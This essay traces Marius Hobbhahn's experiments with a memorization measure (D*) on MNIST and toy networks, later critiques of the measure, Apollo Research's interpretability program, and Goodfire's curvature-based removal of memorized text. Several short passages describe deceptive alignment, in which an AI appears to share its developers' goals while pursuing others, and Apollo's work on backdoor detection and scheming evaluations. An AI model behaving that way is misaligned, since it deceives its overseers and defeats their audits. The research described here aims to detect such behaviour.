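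*Importance Sampling via Local Sensitivity* (2019) uses a version of leverage that avoids this last problem. It adds λ‖v‖² to the denominator, which penalizes directions that need large weights. With λ = 0.01, the two nearly identical examples would each score about one half, as exact copies would.

### Hobbhahn's measurements

Hobbhahn first applied D* to his small replication of double descent. He sorted the examples by score and plotted one curve for each dataset size. He expected high, flat curves for small datasets, because each memorized example gets its own direction. For large datasets, he expected lower, sloping curves with a plateau at the high end, made up of examples that contain learned features. The curves looked as he had predicted. He counted this as mild evidence for D*, because he had stretched all the curves to the same length, which could be visually misleading.

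The curves had to get lower as the dataset grew, as predicted, because with two hidden dimensions the average score is 2/T whatever the network has learned. Only their shape is informative. A polygon of examples gives a flat curve. A pentagon of five features should give a plateau, because at Hobbhahn's sparsity only about 5 percent of examples contain any of the five, and those examples have the longest hidden vectors. The highest scores in a large dataset then belong to examples that the network represents with generalizing features. Olah interpreted high scores on MNIST in the opposite way, so the same score can't have the same meaning in both networks.

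On MNIST, Hobbhahn trained a network on 50,000 random examples and got nearly the same curve as Olah. Strange digits had the highest scores and very regular digits had low scores, but a few strange digits had the lowest. 1s scored lower on average than 0s, which makes sense because 1s look more alike.

Olah had scaled every image to the same length because otherwise thick digits, which have more bright pixels, look like exceptions. This effect can be strong. Under the formula, doubling the length of a single hidden vector raises a score of 0.01 to almost 0.04. But length does not explain the difference between ones and zeros, because that difference was larger after Hobbhahn scaled the images.

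The misclassified training examples were spread almost evenly along the curve, which surprised Hobbhahn. He had expected them at the low end, among the examples the network had supposedly not learned. He then trained networks for 1 to 40 iterations to get different error rates, and the misclassified examples were skewed toward high scores. Scaling the images increased the skew.

This is less puzzling given that the formula for D* includes neither the labels nor the output weights, so a low D* cannot mean that the network failed to learn an example's label. One commenter suggested that the network had applied its usual features to these digits and got the wrong answer, as it might with a 2 that looks like an 8. Such a digit could have an ordinary score. The scores may lean high because unusual digits are harder to classify, especially for a network that has barely trained.

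Hobbhahn varied the other conditions on 5,000 examples. Wider networks had higher curves of roughly the same shape, and he noted that the fixed total explains the height. The closer two networks were in width, the more similarly they ranked the examples. Larger datasets produced flatter curves, which he attributed to standard features covering more examples.

Weight decay had almost no effect, although Hobbhahn had expected it to flatten the curve by pushing the network toward shared features. The formula again partly explains this, because if weight decay shortens all the hidden vectors by the same factor, the numerator and denominator of D* shrink together and every score stays the same.

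### The same curve before training

The most troubling result was that an untrained network's D* curve looked much like the trained network's, and the two networks ranked the examples very similarly. The curve also barely changed over the first ten training batches. Hobbhahn thought this could mean that the network's features change little during training, that the setting was unusual, or that the measure was flawed.

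A commenter on the post argued that many of the findings might be illusions, because a shape present at initialization is not evidence of what the network has learned. They suggested comparing how networks with different seeds rank the examples, to see whether some examples inherently need more room. Hobbhahn had already made this comparison in his seed experiment, and the rank correlation was above 0.87 for every pair of networks. But since an untrained network produces a similar ranking, the agreement could come from the images alone.

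The formula supports the commenter on the main point. D* depends only on the hidden vectors, and applying an invertible linear map to them doesn't change it. If the hidden layer had one unit per pixel, no ReLU and no biases, any invertible weight matrix, random or trained, would give exactly the same scores as the raw pixels. Hobbhahn's layers had a ReLU and biases, so their scores could change with training. His measurements suggest that the scores changed little, and that an image's position on the curve depends mostly on the image.

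The commenter also asked what scores chance alone would produce. If the 50,000 examples had 512-unit hidden vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian centered at zero, nearly all scores would be within 20 percent of the average. Olah's outliers were almost 100 times the typical score. Such a spread requires structure in the data, which a random layer can pass on.

The objection does not show that training left every example's rank unchanged. A rank correlation over thousands of examples barely changes when only a few of them move. If ten out of 5,000 examples moved from the middle of the ranking to the top, the correlation between the old and new rankings would still be about 0.997. Those ten could be the ones an anomaly detector should find. Comparing each example's score before and after training would be a better test than comparing whole curves.

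A random hidden layer can also take part in memorization. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (And Beyond)* shows that when a model with such a layer has far more parameters than the number of training examples times the dimension of the data, the individual examples can be identified from the space their hidden vectors span. In such a model, a high D* at initialization means a direction is available for memorizing an example. Whether the network uses that direction depends on the output weights, which D* does not measure.

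Researchers studying language models later ran into a similar problem with a more elaborate tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units at a time, chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope each unit corresponds to an interpretable feature. They often grade the units automatically. One language model writes an explanation of when a unit is active, and a model then uses the explanation to predict where in a text the unit is active.

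In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The automated interpretability grades were similar in many settings, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. When the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, the grades fell close to chance. This suggests that much of what the grades measured was structure in the text that survives a random network. Heap and colleagues point out that multiplying a sparse combination of directions by any matrix gives another sparse combination of directions. In small examples, they also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They left open which effect explains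 the language-model results.

Another measurement showed a difference that the grades did not. In random models, most units were active on only one or a few distinct tokens. In trained models, units in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as more abstract features would be. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks, together with measures aimed at what training adds. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

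One such measure for D* could use wrong labels. Researchers could train two networks from the same starting weights, one with random labels on a few MNIST images and the other with the correct labels, and compare the scores of those images. The scores would be identical at initialization, so any later difference would come from training.

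## What connects the posts to Apollo's interpretability research?

In October 2022, less than four months before the posts, Hobbhahn published a research agenda, *Science of Deep Learning*. He argued that alignment researchers need to know in much more detail what networks learn and how they learn it during training. Under the agenda, a researcher picks a phenomenon, works out when it occurs and looks inside the network for the cause. The researcher then forms a hypothesis precise enough that two people could agree on an experiment to test it. If the hypothesis survives, the researcher makes a broader, more speculative claim and tests that too.

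The posts follow this pattern for double descent. The full version of the agenda, *Marius' alignment agenda*, had already listed double descent among the things Hobbhahn wanted explained. Its suggested first project was to try many interpretability tools on a small digit classifier and replicate published work, including Anthropic's. Hobbhahn expected no important results from it and mainly wanted practice with the tools.

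Hobbhahn's main worry was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. He had auditing in mind as the practical use. He expected early audits to test only behavior, because such tests are cheap and companies would accept them more easily. A deceptive system could pass them, so auditors would later have to examine the model's internals as well. He could imagine founding an auditing organization but thought he lacked the knowledge, experience and standing for it. Apollo launched about seven months later.

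One commenter on the agenda called it among the least impactful areas alignment researchers could work on, because academics already study why deep learning works and have not settled the question. The commenter also thought any insight into training would help people build stronger models. For example, a researcher might discover that only part of some component matters, remove the rest, and scale up the improved design. Another commenter replied that researchers had neglected understanding models because training works so well without it. Hobbhahn was less skeptical than the first commenter but agreed that some of the work needed caution.

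The agenda also describes an auditing game, in which one player alters a network so that it misbehaves and the other must find what changed. In *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, Hobbhahn hoped that a better understanding of memorization would help detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off. A backdoor is like a memorized example because in both cases the network treats a rare input as a special case.

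### Doubts about publishing

One part of Hobbhahn's results concerned how many concepts a network can store, and he wasn't sure the question was worth pursuing. The answer would help interpretability researchers decide what to look for. If a small transformer could represent only 10,000 concepts, for instance, searching for very obscure ones might be pointless. But he thought the same knowledge would lead fairly directly to more capable models.

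In April 2023 he and Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, wrote about the wider question of whether to publish interpretability research. In a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a participant in the discussions behind that essay recalls that they began partly with concern about H3, a language-model architecture that some people saw as a capabilities advance resulting from interpretability work. Hobbhahn and Chan gave the example of a breakthrough on superposition, which could make models much easier to understand but also make transformers far cheaper to run. They recommended that researchers first share work with high potential to advance capabilities among a few trusted people, and publish low-risk work widely.

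The researchers they consulted disagreed. Neel Nanda, one of Hobbhahn's mentors for the posts, thought research too harmful to publish was usually not worth doing, and worried more about secrecy and paralysis. Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on interpretability at Apollo, wanted stronger norms of confidentiality before the field made discoveries that needed them.

In a report on its first year, Apollo Research (2024) says it initially kept its interpretability work private for six months because of concerns about capabilities. The lack of outside feedback was a bigger drawback than it had expected. Apollo was unsure whether the decision had been right and planned to be more open in future.

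In *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension*, Hobbhahn wrote that he was already working on further posts about memorization in toy transformers and hoped to use the results for anomaly detection. A list of his posts up to early 2025 contains none on the subject. He gave no reason for this. Concern about capabilities may have played a part, but he was also starting an organization. In May 2023, he and Stefan Heimersheim published solutions to two interpretability challenges set by the researcher Stephen Casper, in which solvers had to work out the rule a trained network had learned.

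### Apollo's interpretability program

When Apollo launched in May 2023, it planned to build tests for deception that would eventually combine behavioral evaluations with interpretability. Its founders thought interpretability was not yet ready for the most advanced models, so they split the research into two arms. The interpretability arm was developing a new unsupervised method and continuing an existing approach to superposition. It also planned to benchmark interpretability tools, for example by checking whether they could find backdoors or recover a known algorithm from a network's weights.

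Hobbhahn had hoped to use his memorization research for something close to the backdoor benchmark. But the auditing game was already in his 2022 agenda, and he had taken it from someone else's earlier proposal. So the shared goal doesn't show that the experiments influenced Apollo's plans.

The first-year report credits Lee Sharkey, an Apollo co-founder, with a research agenda called Sparsify and with supervising several projects on sparse autoencoders, though it does not name a head of interpretability. Sharkey was later first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which had five other Apollo researchers as co-authors. Bushnaq was first author of the two papers in which Apollo presented its new method. Hobbhahn ran the organization, and the only project for which the report singles him out is a paper about missing AI evaluations,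 where he was leading the section on loss of control.

### Interpretability from the loss landscape

Hobbhahn is the last-listed author of both papers on the new method. The theory is in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the network's parameters, and a network is degenerate if its parameters can change without changing what it computes. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the next layer multiplies their activations by weights w₁ and w₂. Only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the output, so the two weights amount to one effective parameter.

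Bushnaq and colleagues count such parameters using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models with this kind of redundancy. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space in which the loss is within ε of its minimum. For small ε, this volume often shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. The effective number of parameters is 2λ. In the example above, the low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½ and the effective number is 1. If the neurons varied independently, the region would be an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, which gives 2.

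The theory predicts that training favors more degenerate solutions and that these generalize better. This is close to Hobbhahn's question of why a network switches from storing examples to learning features. But the predictions apply directly only at the lowest possible loss, which real networks rarely reach. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with a measure of how much a changed network's outputs differ from the original's, and they allow a small nonzero tolerance, ε, so that slightly different functions can count as the same.

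The second paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), tests a way to remove some of this redundancy. The method first finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary, drops those with almost no variation, and rescales the rest to equal variance. It then uses gradients to measure how strongly each direction affects the next layer, drops those with no effect, and rotates the rest so that each should interact with as few of that layer's features as possible.

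This worked on two toy problems. In a transformer trained on modular addition, the features formed groups that matched different frequencies in the network's algorithm. In a small image classifier, the features interacted more sparsely than the directions found by ordinary principal component analysis. It mostly failed on language models. Interactions were only slightly sparser in a model with about a million parameters and no sparser in GPT-2 small, and the features were no easier to interpret. Apollo concluded in its first-year report that the team had moved to large models before it was sure enough of its results on toy ones.

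### Shared questions and documented influence

No source credits Hobbhahn's posts with shaping this research, and the introductions to the two papers do not cite them. In a summary of the papers, Apollo Research traces the framework to singular learning theory and to the observation that training lowers the loss and produces models that generalize. For its work on sparse autoencoders, Apollo points in its report to earlier research by some of its members.

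Hobbhahn's experiments assumed superposition, but the team behind the Local Interaction Basis deliberately left it out. They wanted to use the simplest version of the theory and to pursue an approach that did not depend on the same ideas as other research. After the negative results, they suggested that methods that allow for superposition might find more interpretable features.

The new method and D* overlap mathematically because both use the inverse of the same kind of covariance matrix. After the method rescales a layer's activations, the squared length of an example's vector equals T times the D* that the example would have if the average activation were subtracted first. This overlap is only weak evidence of influence, because such matrices are standard tools and two teams could easily arrive at them independently.

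The clearest link is Heimersheim. In both posts, Hobbhahn thanks him for discussions, and the two later worked together on the two loss-landscape papers. Some of Apollo's other research was also related. Jake Mendel, for example, worked on a mathematical framework for computation in superposition, the problem Hobbhahn had run into when he tried to undo a random projection. Ideas may have passed between the projects in conversation, but there is no record of which ones.

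By comparison, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) cites research on loss-landscape degeneracy as a direct inspiration for its method. The method splits a network's parameters into simple components, with as few as possible needed for any one input. It can find parameters that matter for some inputs but can be removed for others, without researchers choosing those inputs in advance.

Bushnaq, Sharkey and the engineer Dan Braun, who helped develop this line of research, have since left Apollo for Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpretability. Apollo is now best known for evaluating whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Hobbhahn has added a note to his 2022 agenda saying that he now has a more specific one at Apollo and may no longer agree with everything in the old document.

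### Finding memorization in the weights of larger models

At Goodfire, Bushnaq returned to memorization, a subject of Hobbhahn's posts. He is the third of four authors, all at Goodfire, on *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025). The paper tried to separate the weights that transformers use for memorized data from those they use more generally. Its review of earlier research cites the 2024 work on degeneracy but not Hobbhahn's posts.

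Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier researchers had found high curvature around individual memorized examples, since small changes to the weights can destroy an exact memory. Merullo and colleagues point out that the pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one example in 1,000 and zero for the rest, which gives an average of 0.1. A direction that all the examples share, with a curvature of only 1 for each, has an average of 1 and so looks more curved.

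For each weight matrix W they edited, the researchers collected the input activations a and the gradients g at its output, using about 20 million tokens of text for the language models. They then computed two matrices of averages:

A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]

If v_j is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue α_j, and u_i is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue γ_i, the average curvature along the weight direction u_i v_jᵀ is approximately γ_i α_j. The researchers rewrote W as a sum of these directions and kept the ones with the largest products until those products made up a set share of the total. For example, if G has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, and a cutoff of 60 percent keeps only the first direction.

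They applied this cutoff to parts of three layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared the result with BalancedSubnet, which needs examples of the text to be forgotten, and truncated SVD, which removes the weakest directions of a weight matrix without using any data. The table shows how often each model completed memorized passages exactly, along with its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

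| Model | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Truncated SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The curvature edit generalized much better than BalancedSubnet to quotations that neither method had targeted. But truncated SVD did almost as well as the curvature edit, so the 7B results are only weak evidence that curvature is what matters. The gap between the two was larger in a 1B model, which still recited 27.7 percent of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6 percent after SVD. The curvature edit does not need labeled examples of memorization, although the researchers used some to choose which layers to edit.

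An experiment with images gives a cleaner test because the researchers knew what the model had to memorize. They gave random labels to 10 percent of the training images, then trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters. After the edit, the model gave the random label for 3.5 percent of these images, down from 81.6 percent, and the true label for 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. Apparently, the model had learned features that could correctly classify many of the mislabeled images, but other weights overrode them.

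In language models the separation was less clean. The edited 7B model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original performance on logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86 percent on recalling facts without a source and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. On one word problem it wrote the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may depend on directions with few other uses. Low average curvature can't distinguish between these explanations. Accuracy also fell more on rarer facts, dropping by 78 percent for naming companies' chief executives.

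The results are also roughly what one would expect if memorized text had a higher D*. The matrix A equals H, from the formula for D*, divided by the number of examples, so an example has a high D* when it is unusually active along directions with small eigenvalues. At one layer of the 7B model, memorized text was 23.1 percent more active than other text along the lower half of the directions, while other text was 26 percent more active along the top tenth. However, Merullo and colleagues did not calculate D*, and they ranked the directions using gradients as well as activations. The gradients measure how much a change in the layer's output would affect the model's predictions, which D* does not include.
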